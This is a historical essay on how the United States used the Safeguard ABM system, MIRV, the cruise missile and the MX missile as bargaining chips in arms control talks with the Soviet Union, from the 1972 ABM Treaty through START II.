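### The treaty and the Grand Forks site

The number of ABM sites remained open until April 1972, when members of the two delegations went skiing together in Lapland. On the flight back to Helsinki, the American Raymond Garthoff and two Soviet colleagues discussed giving each side two sites, one at its capital and one at an ICBM field. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, read these terms to Kissinger in Moscow on 22 April, and Kissinger accepted them. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 26 May. Its main provisions were:

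- Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around an ICBM field, at least 1,300 kilometres apart.
- Each site could have up to 100 interceptors and 100 launchers, inside a circle with a radius of 150 kilometres.
- Neither side could defend its whole territory, or develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

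The ban on space-based systems later led to a dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative. The treaty also limited large radars, which an ABM system needs to track incoming warheads. Smith tried to preserve the link to offensive weapons by warning that the United States would withdraw if the two sides did not reach a fuller agreement on them within five years. They did not reach one, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

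*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Kissinger's office wrote around the time of the Moscow summit, stated that the full Safeguard system could not pass Congress "under any circumstances" and that the four-site version tended to win support only as a "bargaining chip". It therefore recommended comparing the treaty with having no agreement, in which case the Soviet Union could build a comprehensive system while the United States might lack the political support to compete. These were talking points for answering critics, so the office had a motive to play down the American concession. But the aides had reached much the same view of Congress in their memorandum of January 1971, when they had no finished treaty to defend.

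The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2 on 3 August 1972 (Lang, *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, 2017). Congress then refused to pay for a site at Washington. In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that reduced each side to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States kept Grand Forks.

Accounts differ on when Grand Forks closed. Woolf writes that it operated briefly in 1974 before the United States closed it as not cost-effective. Burr dates the closure to 1975–76, after Congress learned that the Army intended to make the site non-operational. The later date is more likely, because Burr also reports that the Ford administration wanted to keep the site, and Ford took office only in August 1974. Burr writes that this was the first time Congress had ended a nuclear weapons program on its own initiative. The United States thus gave up the last part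 of Safeguard without asking for anything in return.

### Did Safeguard bring Moscow to the treaty?

Cooper believes American weapons programs helped produce the treaty. After the Soviet refusal of 1967, the United States went ahead with both MIRV and an ABM system, and Moscow signed less than five years later. Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defense, took a similar view after visiting the North Dakota site in September 1972. Lang reports that he called the ABM system a "catalyst" and said the Soviet side had worried most about defensive weapons. Cooper describes the evidence as circumstantial. It also doesn't distinguish Safeguard's effect from that of MIRV, whose extra warheads gave Moscow a separate reason to lose interest in an ABM race.

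Woolf doubts that Safeguard was necessary. The United States changed the program's purpose several times, and Soviet leaders probably knew how little support it had and took it less seriously as a result. Foreign governments could see that support was weak. In June 1969 Canada's ambassador in Washington reported that a Senate committee had approved Safeguard by only 10 votes to 7, and he predicted a floor vote of perhaps 51 to 49 (the report appears in the University of Toronto's *Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*). Woolf adds that Soviet leaders may have had their own doubts about the cost and feasibility of missile defence, in which case they might have sought limits even without an American program. Cooper replies that treaties followed American build-ups too often to be a coincidence, but that pattern is weak evidence about the ABM Treaty in particular.

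The available Soviet evidence partly supports both. On 28 November 1969, in the first weeks of the talks, Semenov said that an ABM race would threaten "equal security", and he was concerned that even a thin defence could grow into a system that made a first strike easier. In July 1971 he made the same complaint about the American sites at missile fields, which he called the "nucleus" of a wider defence. If that fear was real, a weakly supported program could still have worried Moscow because of what it might become. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had greatly scaled back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the system. This supports Woolf's point about feasibility.

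All of this evidence comes from American records of what Soviet negotiators said or American intelligence estimates of what Soviet planners thought. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that historians have few Soviet documents. Negotiators also have reasons to exaggerate or hide their fears, so their conduct is somewhat better evidence than their words. Soviet negotiators took up the capitals-only offer quickly and kept returning to it for more than a year. In late 1971 they proposed an explicit ban on defending a country's whole territory.

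Moscow showed interest in very low ABM limits in April 1970, four months before the Senate voted to expand Safeguard beyond the two sites Congress had already funded. The expansion therefore cannot explain that interest. It might explain why Moscow, in February 1971, accepted the link to offensive missiles that it had previously resisted. But Kissinger believed he had other leverage at the time, especially the Soviet desire for an agreement on the status of Berlin. Moscow may also have given up little by accepting the link. Kissinger's office conceded in its notes that the Soviet Union perhaps never intended to build more ICBMs than the freeze allowed.

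The two sites already under way, with the possibility of more, seem to have been enough to secure a treaty limiting ABM systems. The argument that the later sites gained something extra depends on the ICBM freeze, and it remains unproven without Soviet records of the decision.

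## Weapons worth more to their owner than the trade: MIRV and the cruise missile

Safeguard was easy to trade because few people in Washington valued it. MIRV had far more support. Michael Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) describes the Pentagon as "passionate" about MIRV and lukewarm about missile defence. Some American officials nevertheless wanted to exchange MIRV for a halt in Soviet missile building, and a few years later others hoped to trade the cruise missile, but the United States kept both.

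### The argument over a MIRV ban

According to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), President Johnson approved the MIRV program in January 1965 as a precaution against Soviet missile defences and a cheap way to add warheads. McNamara and the State Department came to oppose the program because they expected the Soviet Union to copy it, while the Joint Chiefs wanted MIRV sooner. The United States first flight-tested MIRV in August 1968. By mid-June 1969 it had flown seven tests on Minuteman missiles and scheduled 21 more for the following year. Hayes later argued that a ban would be hard to enforce once those tests were over.

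Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed in May 1969 that both sides "stop where we are" by building no more missile launchers and giving up MIRV and ABM systems. His agency warned that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of 400 large SS-9 missiles and so aim 3,200 warheads at the Minuteman force. Two of Kissinger's aides came to favour Smith's idea. Laird agreed in June that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, but had changed his mind by September because he doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet ABM work.

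Smith treated MIRV as a bargaining chip. In November he told Kissinger that suspending MIRV tests was the only thing Moscow might consider a fair return for halting its missile construction. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already rejected this exchange in August. Wheeler (1969), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, argued that if the Soviet Union stopped building missiles, the appropriate American concession was to stop building them too. But the United States had no plans to build more launchers, and Kissinger's office later acknowledged that MIRV was the only U.S. offensive program under way. Wheeler's exchange would therefore have offered Moscow almost nothing.

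Wheeler also gave reasons for MIRV besides Soviet defences. He said the United States needed more warheads to cover a growing list of Soviet targets, including some 300 ICBM launchers then under construction. He conceded that American intelligence could detect full-range MIRV tests if Moscow conducted them in the usual way, but he thought Moscow might find other ways to test.

Nixon agreed with the military. He told Kissinger in October that MIRV was the only issue on which he really wanted to "hold the line", and he forbade the delegation to raise it when the talks opened in Helsinki. The Soviet delegation did not raise it either. Smith suspected that the Soviets expected Congress and public opinion to force the Americans to raise it first. The Soviet silence could also mean that Soviet leaders had little interest in a ban, and Kieninger acknowledges that nobody knows whether they would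 have accepted Smith's plan.

### The offer of April 1970

In March 1970 Nixon ordered his staff to prepare four options for the next round of talks, only one of which banned MIRVs (State Department, *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, 1970). Even supporters of a ban were not pressing for an immediate decision, although MIRV tests were continuing. *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memorandum (Spiers, 1970), argued that a MIRV ban with very low ABM levels would serve American security best. But it recommended exploring the Soviet position on MIRVs while first seeking a limited agreement on the numbers of major offensive weapons.

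The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution from Edward Brooke, a Republican, that called for the United States and the Soviet Union to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. The administration proposed a MIRV ban in April, and the Soviet Union responded with its own proposal for a ban.

| Proposal | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
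| Soviet Union | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

Each proposal suited the side that made it. Under the American plan, the United States could have manufactured proven MIRVs and stored them, because it had nearly finished its tests. The Soviet Union had not begun testing and could not have developed a reliable MIRV. Under the Soviet plan, Moscow could have caught up through testing, while the United States would have had to trust that Soviet factories were not producing the weapon. Moscow also refused to admit inspectors. Krepon adds that the American conditions included inspection of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars, as well as visits to missile sites.

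Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger wrote the offer to satisfy Congress and expected Moscow to refuse it. Kissinger's memoirs give this some support. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk, he wrote that the proposal would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations". Dobrynin recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were smart to suggest banning something only the Americans had. Kissinger's office instead blamed the failure on Moscow's refusal of inspection. Moscow did refuse, but American experts disagreed about whether inspection was necessary. The president's advisory committee on arms control, chaired by John McCloy, and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought intelligence could monitor a ban without inspection.

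Nixon at first treated the demand for inspection as something to bargain with. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, he told his advisers in June 1969 to raise it and, "if you give it away get something for it", but he never gave it away. In a paper published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, McCloy's committee pointed out that the United States had never proposed a test ban without on-site inspection. The committee suggested adding a test ban to the Soviet proposal, so that it would cover testing, production and deployment. This looks like the most promising compromise, although Moscow might have refused it.

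It also came late. The United States finished its MIRV tests in the summer of 1970. Histories usually date the first deployment, on Minuteman III missiles, to June of that year, although Kieninger puts it in 1971 or 1972. When Smith made his proposal in 1969, the United States had flown no more than a quarter of its planned Minuteman tests, and a ban would have required both countries to give up a weapon that neither had fully proved. A year later, a test ban would have bound only the Soviet Union, and a full ban would have required the United States to give up a finished weapon. Wheeler thought the opportunity might already have passed by August 1969, because Moscow might conclude from the early flights that the Americans had mastered the technology.

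### Why MIRV outlived its original target

Officials understood that the case for MIRV depended partly on Soviet missile defences. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of Kissinger's aides, wrote in December 1969 that a total ban on ABM systems "leads logically to a ban on MIRVs". In July 1970 Packard observed that MIRV would be easier to defend in Congress if the Soviet Union kept an ABM system around Moscow. Kieninger believes that protecting MIRV was one reason the White House resisted a complete ABM ban.

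The ABM Treaty of 1972 still removed most of the original case for MIRV. It allowed the Soviet Union 200 interceptors against 1,710 American long-range missiles, or fewer than one for every eight warheads even if each missile carried only one. A Soviet first strike would have left fewer missiles to retaliate, but the Soviet Union could not have built enough interceptors to match the remaining missiles without breaking the treaty.

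By then MIRV also allowed the administration to say that the United States was still ahead, even though the Interim Agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missiles. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. Kissinger's office noted that MIRV would increase the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from 1,100 to 2,100, and listed the freedom to continue the program among the merits of the agreement. If it had given up MIRV, the administration would have lost its best answer to the charge that it had accepted inferiority.

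MIRV was very valuable to its holder from the start (a high K in the earlier illustration), but the White House also underestimated W, the value of the concession. The main gain from a mutual ban would have been a Soviet missile force without MIRVs. In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five-year agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began testing them in 1973 and deploying them in 1974.

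Kissinger then tried to trade for restraint on MIRVs, which he had earlier declined to do. In April 1973 he gave Nixon three options (Kissinger 1973, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). The most ambitious would have left the Soviet Union with no MIRVs, while the United States stopped adding its own and gave up its new Trident submarine. Another would have barred MIRVs only from Soviet ICBMs, without restricting Trident. In May he proposed to Brezhnev a freeze on tests of land-based MIRVs, which Brezhnev flatly rejected. Kissinger privately called the American position on MIRV "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". By 1974 he was considering whether to give up Trident or the B-1 bomber in return for Soviet limits.

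The limits on offer loosened each time. According to Kissinger's memoirs, excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, some officials in 1974 wanted to hold the Soviet Union to 360 intercontinental missiles with MIRVs, and the administration considered 1,000 intolerable. SALT II allowed 1,200. Kissinger cited these figures to blame his domestic opponents for blocking an earlier agreement, but they also show what the United States lost by waiting until after 1970.

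He expressed regret at least twice. At a press briefing on 3 December 1974, shortly after a summit with Brezhnev in Vladivostok, he said he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about "the implications of a MIRVed world". In 1979 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk cites a memorandum of July 1970 in which he explained to Nixon how Soviet MIRVs would threaten American ICBMs, so he seems to have understood the risk and judged that the immediate advantage was worth it.

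### A cruise missile proposed as leverage

Laird proposed a long-range cruise missile for submarines in June 1972, within a month of the Moscow summit. Huisken (1980) finds in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* that neither Laird nor John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, had a convincing military rationale for it. Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match the Soviet build-up. Foster worried that advanced Soviet anti-aircraft missiles might stop ballistic warheads, and wanted a weapon that flew underneath them.

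Bargaining was part of the original plan for the American cruise missile. The Soviet Union already had naval cruise missiles and had refused to discuss them in SALT I. American officials concluded that it would have little reason to negotiate over them until the United States had similar missiles. Huisken considers the Soviet missiles a marginal threat to the American homeland, so even a successful trade might have gained the United States little.

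In *Cruise Missiles* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Krepon also traces the modern cruise missile to the Nixon administration's search for leverage. He quotes William Clements, a senior Pentagon official, who recalled in 1977 that he had suggested the program at a National Security Council meeting and that Kissinger had approved it. Clements does not say there that Kissinger wanted a bargaining chip, but Kissinger did push for the missile while the military was reluctant. In autumn 1975, Kissinger complained that two years earlier he "couldn't even get Defense to agree" to put cruise missiles on a bomber, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

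The technology improved quickly enough to change the military's view. The submarine version was about 20 feet long and 21 inches wide, to fit a torpedo tube, and looked about as large as a seagull on radar. It flew below 200 feet at some 530 miles per hour. Its inertial guidance drifted over a long flight, so at intervals a radar altimeter measured the height of the ground below, and the missile's computer compared the readings with a stored map and corrected its course. Huisken reports ranges above 2,000 miles in tests and an expected accuracy of 100 to 300 feet. The same engine and guidance system served versions launched from the air, the sea and, later, the ground.

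### Soviet demand and the Pentagon's change of mind

Huisken dates clear signs of deep Soviet concern to late 1974 or early 1975. In August 1975 Dobrynin told Kissinger that Moscow could not accept an agreement that left the United States free to put 11,000 uncounted warheads on air-launched cruise missiles. The Soviet Union would have to pay for more air defences and its own cruise missile program, just when the Politburo wanted to cut military spending. Dobrynin had reason to exaggerate, but the OSD Historical Office describes Soviet leaders as terrified of the technology, and they consistently proposed restricting it.

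The Pentagon was finding uses for the missile in the same months. Schlesinger, still defense secretary, expected conventionally armed cruise missiles to be a major weapon of the following decade. He also wanted sea-launched ones for limited nuclear strikes, such as one on the Soviet port of Murmansk if the Soviet Union invaded Norway. Fifty or sixty would be enough for such missions. Air-launched missiles would let old B-52 bombers attack from outside Soviet air defenses. "We cannot abandon these types of weapons," he told the National Security Council.

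The missiles' threat to the Soviet Union created the demand for a trade, but it also strengthened this attachment. Clements boasted that the missiles drove Soviet leaders "up the wall" because their defences could not stop them. In a 1977 study, Robert Pfaltzgraff and Jacquelyn Davis estimated that Moscow would have to spend $10 billion to $15 billion on air defence, money it would otherwise probably put into offensive weapons.

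Kissinger was by now arguing against the weapon he had promoted. In the conversation of autumn 1975 he said, "we've got a massive problem with these escalating cruise missile programs". He objected particularly to Schlesinger's wish to exempt conventional versions, because nobody could tell them from nuclear ones. He argued that the Soviet Union could build missiles with interchangeable warheads, put them on old medium-range bombers and threaten the United States. He called this "a road to strategic disaster". He plainly regretted where the cruise missile program had led, though he was less explicit than he had been about MIRV and did not say that starting the program had been a mistake.

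The cruise missile became the most difficult issue in SALT II, along with the Soviet Backfire, a medium-range bomber that the Pentagon wanted to count as a strategic weapon. In December 1975 Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that an agreement was "within our grasp", according to a transcript released by the National Security Archive (2014). The next month he took to Moscow a Pentagon-backed proposal to count Backfire under the overall ceiling. In return, the United States would have counted ships carrying long-range cruise missiles under the limit on MIRVs.

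While Kissinger was in Moscow, Admiral James Holloway told the National Security Council that the Navy had no program to put cruise missiles on surface ships. The Navy had not thought much about them because "they are not that good", and the Pentagon had included them in the limit partly to help kill the idea. "I am dumbfounded," Ford replied. A few months earlier, Schlesinger had said the Navy was eager for a ship whose cruise missiles would give it the striking power of an aircraft carrier. The Pentagon had offered to limit a weapon that the Navy did not want and was not building. The ship-launched missile was expendable, but it would have lost its value as a bargaining chip if Moscow had learned what Holloway told Ford.

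Soviet negotiators offered to allow long-range cruise missiles on heavy bombers but wanted to limit all others to 600 kilometres. The Pentagon had sought up to 1,500 kilometres for sea-launched missiles. In February 1976 the new defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, persuaded a reluctant Ford to propose leaving both cruise missiles and Backfire to a later negotiation, with temporary restrictions on each. The talks then stalled, and Ford left office without a treaty.

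The best time to trade was probably around the beginning of 1975, when Moscow had shown that it wanted limits and the United States had not yet decided what the missile was for. Huisken notes that this uncertainty helped the Soviet negotiators, and that American enthusiasm for the missile later restricted what US negotiators could offer. An early, simple ban would also have been easier to verify, because an observer could not reliably judge a cruise missile's range or warhead from its appearance, its test flights or the aircraft or ship carrying it. Banning the whole class before testing would have avoided the need for many of these distinctions, although the Soviet Union would have had to include its own naval missiles. In October 1976 the arms control specialists Paul Doty, Albert Carnesale and Michael Nacht wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that a complete ban was no longer realistic.

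President Carter raised the missile's value again in 1977, when he cancelled the B-1 and made air-launched cruise missiles central to the future of the bomber force. SALT II limited each side to a combined total of 1,320 multiple-warhead ballistic missiles and bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles, of which no more than 1,200 could be ballistic missiles. Only bombers carrying cruise missiles could fill the other 120 places, which gave both sides a reason to build cruise missiles. By December 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

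## Funding a missile in order to negotiate: MX, the Scowcroft Commission and START

The cruise missile became harder to trade as the armed services found uses for it. MX ran into trouble because two administrations could not find a place to base it where it would survive an attack. By 1983 the White House was telling Congress that the negotiators in Geneva needed the missile, and members of Congress were asking for changes in the American negotiating position in exchange for their votes.

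### A missile with nowhere safe to go

MX, which Reagan renamed Peacekeeper, weighed almost 100 tons and carried ten warheads accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, while the Minuteman III carried three. The extra warheads also made MX a more attractive target, since an attack on one silo could destroy all ten.

Carter approved full-scale development of the MX in June 1979. In September he proposed shuttling the missiles among many more shelters than there were missiles, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter. Zwart (2012) puts the original plan at 200 missiles. The scheme needed so much land that it met strong local opposition, and Reagan rejected it in October 1981. His administration later proposed 100 new silos built close together, a layout known as Dense Pack. Its designers expected the first Soviet warheads to wreck those arriving just behind them, an effect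 called fratricide.

In December 1982 the House voted by a margin of 69 to refuse money to begin producing the MX, as Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted* reported. John Burton, a California Democrat, criticized Dense Pack, the plan to base the missiles close together, by calling Pearl Harbor "the original Dense Pack". Congress also withheld $825 million for engineering and flight tests until it approved a new basing plan.

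As the military case for MX weakened, the arms control argument mattered more. The Christian Science Monitor reported that month that one House member called it "the only decent argument the administration has". The article pointed out that the two governments could have banned new land-based missiles with multiple warheads in SALT II, but that the Carter administration had declined. The article also argued that Congress could best encourage such a ban by refusing to pay for MX.

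### What the Scowcroft Commission recommended

In January 1983 Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft to resolve the deadlock over the MX missile. Its members and senior counsellors included Clements, Haig, Kissinger, Laird, Schlesinger and Rumsfeld, who between them had dealt with Safeguard, MIRV and the cruise missile.

The President's Commission on Strategic Forces reported in April that the government had made the problem almost insoluble by asking too much of one missile. It wanted a large, accurate weapon that it could deploy quickly, that could survive without help from the rest of the triad, and that would fit under treaties limiting the number of launchers. Those treaties made matters worse, because a country with a fixed allowance of launchers has a reason to put as many warheads as possible on each. The commission proposed three steps:

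- Deploy 100 MX missiles promptly in existing Minuteman silos.
- Design a 15-ton missile with a single warhead, soon nicknamed Midgetman, to enter service in the early 1990s.
- Negotiate limits on warheads instead of launchers, so that both countries could move towards small missiles.

A single-warhead missile is a poor target, and Midgetman would also be light enough to move around on a vehicle.

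The commission accepted that silos would become steadily more vulnerable, but argued that Soviet planners could not catch both the silos and the bombers by surprise. Missiles fired from Soviet submarines near the American coast would reach the bomber bases long before Soviet ICBMs reached the silos. If the Soviet Union launched everything at once, the United States would have more than a quarter of an hour after the first explosions to fire its own ICBMs. If the submarines waited so that all the warheads landed together, many bombers would have time to take off. The argument works only if Soviet planners believe that a president might launch within that quarter of an hour.

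The commission also saw MX as a way to get Moscow to limit its own ICBMs. It believed that the ABM Treaty had come about only because the United States had an ABM program, and it applied the same reasoning to ICBMs. The Soviet Union had deployed more than 600 missiles as large as MX or larger. The commission thought it "illusory" to expect a satisfactory limit on them if the United States cancelled the only new ICBM it could deploy that decade. It argued that better guidance for the old Minuteman missiles would not give Moscow the same incentive, and that cancelling MX after spending over $5 billion on it would suggest a lack of national will.

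This was an argument for deploying MX, and the commission named no Soviet concession that would stop the deployment. It also gave the missile several purposes that would remain even if Moscow cut its ICBMs. MX would threaten hardened military targets in defence of NATO, carry decoys if the Soviet Union expanded its missile defences, and could launch important satellites if the space shuttle was unavailable. Each purpose raised the value of keeping the missile, the K of the earlier illustration. The New Leader's *The Politics of Saving the MX* called the report "a shrewdly crafted political package" and a recipe for acquiring MX and nothing more. That is unfair to the proposals for Midgetman and warhead limits, which changed the direction of policy, but it fits the section on MX quite well.

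### Votes in return for a new START position

Reagan endorsed the report on 19 April. Ten days later, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Republican senators William Cohen and Charles Percy and the Democrat Sam Nunn asked him for three commitments. They wanted him to rewrite the American START proposal along the commission's lines, begin work on the small missile at once, and pursue a "build-down", under which each country would remove two nuclear warheads for every new one it deployed.

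Reagan agreed to most of this on 12 May. In his *Letter to Three Senators Concerning the Strategic Modernization Program* (1983), he promised to review the START proposal, give the small missile high priority and develop a build-down with the senators. He said he would limit MX to "the minimum number needed", which would depend partly on Soviet programs and arms agreements. A nearly identical letter to Thomas Foley, the House Democratic whip, leaves out the build-down (Reagan Library, 1983).

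In the House, the Democrats Les Aspin, Norman Dicks and Albert Gore led a group of moderates who obtained similar written assurances. Gore had argued for small single-warhead missiles before the commission took up the idea. Aspin, a former opponent of MX, also had a partisan reason for the deal. He said that if Democrats gave Reagan the missile, "it's up to the president to get an arms control agreement", and the party could hold Reagan accountable if he failed. The remark appears in *MX Missiles* (2024), a Reagan Library file of press clippings from that summer.

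Both chambers released the $825 million in late May. The House margin, recorded in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* (1983), was comfortable, but later House votes were much closer. The last result in the table comes from the Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985).

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For–against | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 1983 | House | Release money for MX and its basing | 239–186 | Voteview |
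| 25 May 1983 | Senate | Release money for MX and its basing | 59–39 | Voteview |
| 20 July 1983 | House | Remove authority to buy MX | 207–220 | Voteview |
| 26 July 1983 | Senate | Hart: no production or deployment | 41–58 | Voteview |
| 1 November 1983 | House | Addabbo: remove $2.2 billion for MX | 208–217 | Voteview |
| 7 November 1983 | Senate | Bumpers: remove money for MX | 37–56 | Voteview |
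| March 1985 | House | Final approval for 21 more missiles | 217–210 | Los Angeles Times |

The administration won every time, but its margin in the House fell from 53 votes to 13, then 9, then 7. Its supporters also attached conditions. The day after the Senate vote in May, 18 Republican senators told Reagan that they had agreed to flight tests but not to deploying 100 missiles. The defence authorisation for 1984 allowed the Air Force to buy only 21 missiles for deployment, and required it to have the first ten in silos by the end of 1986.

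### The price quoted to Moscow

In June 1983 Senator Claiborne Pell asked the administration under what circumstances it would abandon MX. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that the United States would go ahead unless the Soviet Union reversed its build-up and gave up its medium and heavy ICBMs, of which it had 818. Officials then explained that Adelman meant deeper cuts than those in the American START proposal, which would already have limited the Soviet Union to 210, but not the elimination of all the missiles.

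Percy welcomed the letter as the first public sign that the administration would accept a fair trade. Nunn said it showed that MX was a bargaining chip after all and "the only question is the price". Cohen thought Moscow would reject the price outright, because ICBMs were the core of its strategic force. A senior official agreed that the trade was "just not in the cards", and another said the letter was not a signal to the Russians.

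The trade was far too unfavorable to Moscow, which would have had to give up most of its more than 5,000 ICBM warheads to prevent the United States from deploying 1,000 in silos that Soviet missiles could already threaten. The clarifications also suggest that the administration had written the letter mainly for the Senate, since it would probably not have denied making an offer if it had wanted Moscow to consider one.

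### Congress and the White House as negotiators

Congress obtained changes in the START proposal. In June the administration relaxed its proposed limit of 850 ballistic missiles, which would have left little room for small missiles. It also offered limits on bombers and air-launched cruise missiles from the start of an agreement, and more choice in how to limit the lifting power of Soviet missiles. In remarks published by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan said "an extensive series of private meetings" with members of Congress had preceded the revision.

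The next demand was a "double build-down", which Cohen, Percy and Nunn proposed to Scowcroft on 9 September in a letter now in the Reagan Library (2024). The United States and the Soviet Union would each cut from 8,000 or 9,000 ballistic missile warheads to about 5,000. They would also halve the overall destructive capacity of their missiles and bombers. A country that deployed a new warhead on a large multiple-warhead ICBM might have to retire three old ones, which would favour small missiles. The senators noted that Congress would soon hold key votes on MX.

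The next day, Reagan's advisers met to decide how to respond. A paper for the meeting, attached to national security adviser William Clark's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Clark)*, shows that officials understood that Congress wanted changes as the "quid pro quo" for supporting new weapons. They saw no need for fundamental changes to the START position and expected Moscow to react badly to a build-down, but concluded that the administration had to offer one to secure its defence programs.

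Their preferred version would remove about 440 warheads a year, taking each side from 8,800 to 5,000 in a little over eight years. The 8,800 figure was calculated as if every missile carried the largest number of warheads ever tested on it. The United States had about 7,300 deployed, and the paper warned that critics might accuse the administration of offering to remove 1,500 warheads that did not exist. Reagan added a build-down to the American proposal in October.

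So in 1983 the White House was bargaining mainly with Congress. It gave up parts of its negotiating position in exchange for MX funding, while Moscow gave nothing. The bargain held because both the White House and Congress could check it. Members could read the new proposals, and the president would need their votes again within months. They had good reason to fund the missile in instalments, because they could not tell whether he wanted a treaty.

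The instalments also made MX harder to stop. Representative Les AuCoin warned in May 1983 that no strategic weapon had ever been permanently cancelled after reaching that stage of funding, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984). Safeguard is arguably an exception, since Congress closed it after the Army had built it, but he was right about MX production.

The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* argued that tying MX to a more flexible negotiating position in effect gave Moscow a veto over the missile. Moscow had no formal veto, but it could influence the votes in Congress. Clark's paper said that Soviet negotiators might show some interest in a build-down just to encourage its supporters there. If Congress might cancel MX anyway, Moscow had less reason to make concessions in exchange for its removal. Spiers had seen the same danger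 with Safeguard in 1970.

### Appeals from Geneva and the cap of 50

The Soviet walkout at the end of 1983 did not weaken the administration's argument at home. Edward Rowny, the American START negotiator, said in 1984 that one-sided cuts would reward Moscow for its intransigence (Costlow 2021, *An Overlooked Aid to Arms Control*). Reagan warned the House that without MX the Soviet Union would have much less incentive to return to the talks. Speaker Thomas O'Neill retorted that the president would say anything to win on the missile.

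The administration used the same argument when talks resumed in March 1985. It asked for $1.5 billion for 21 more missiles, and Reagan presented MX as a bargaining chip for Geneva, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1.5 Billion Asked for 21 MX Missiles*. The White House's *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* told Congress that the chances of an equitable agreement would be "substantially lowered" without MX. The administration had now argued that Congress must fund MX to keep the Soviets negotiating, to bring them back after they left, and to get results once they returned. It made this argument whatever the Soviets did, so the argument itself cannot show that MX affected their behavior.

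The House approved the 21 missiles by seven votes. In May, however, the Senate voted to cap deployment in existing silos at 50, half the planned force, and the program never grew beyond that. Congress made this cut without receiving anything from Moscow in return. The Los Angeles Times' *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?* quoted a senior Pentagon official as saying that to get more missiles, the administration would "have to eat crow and go for some form of mobility".

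### What the treaties did to MX

START, signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, not counting some of the weapons on bombers. No more than 4,900 of the warheads could be on ballistic missiles, and no more than 1,540 on heavy ICBMs. The heavy-ICBM limit halved the number of warheads on Soviet SS-18s, a cut that had been an American priority throughout the negotiations. The United States kept all 50 of its MX missiles.

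Russia agreed to give up its remaining SS-18s only in START II, which President George H. W. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed on 3 January 1993. The treaty would have reduced each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned all land-based missiles with more than one, including Russia's SS-24, which also carried ten. These terms were close to those Adelman had named ten years earlier, but the Soviet Union had since collapsed, and Yeltsin knew that Russia could not afford to maintain its forces even at START levels. Woolf adds that the Pentagon had lost interest in MX by then, partly because it had never found an acceptable mobile basing scheme.

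START II never took effect. Russian officials worried about the cost of restructuring their forces, and NATO's enlargement and its 1999 war over Kosovo reminded them of their weakness. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, and Russia withdrew from START II in response. Russia kept its SS-18s, while the United States retired its last MX missiles in 2005, although no treaty required it to. Woolf concludes that a state may later abandon terms it accepted when weak, a problem of enforcement that leverage at the signing cannot solve.

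### Did the build-up produce START?

Woolf concludes that MX never really served as a bargaining chip. She finds no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to cancel it, and nobody debating the missile in 1983 could have foreseen START II. She also doubts that the wider build-up sped up START. Defence spending rose from $317 billion in 1981 to $426 billion in 1986, but during those years the talks made no progress and the Soviet Union walked out. The negotiations gained momentum only after spending levelled off. New American weapons may even have slowed the talks, because negotiators had to agree on how to count each one.

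Cooper thinks the build-up worked much as the administration had told Congress it would. The United States was developing Midgetman and a rail-based version of MX while proposing limits on the large and mobile missiles in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Moscow could accept the limits or lose its lead anyway. In his account, START closed the gap, which allowed the United States to curtail MX production and cancel both mobile programs.

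He is wrong about MX production, which Congress had capped six years before START. His argument is stronger for the mobile missiles. Bush cancelled the rail version of MX in September 1991, two months after signing the treaty, and Midgetman the following January. But START limited mobile missiles without banning them, and a failed coup in Moscow had shaken the Soviet government in August 1991. The treaty and the Soviet collapse both made the programs less necessary, and the dates don't show which mattered more.

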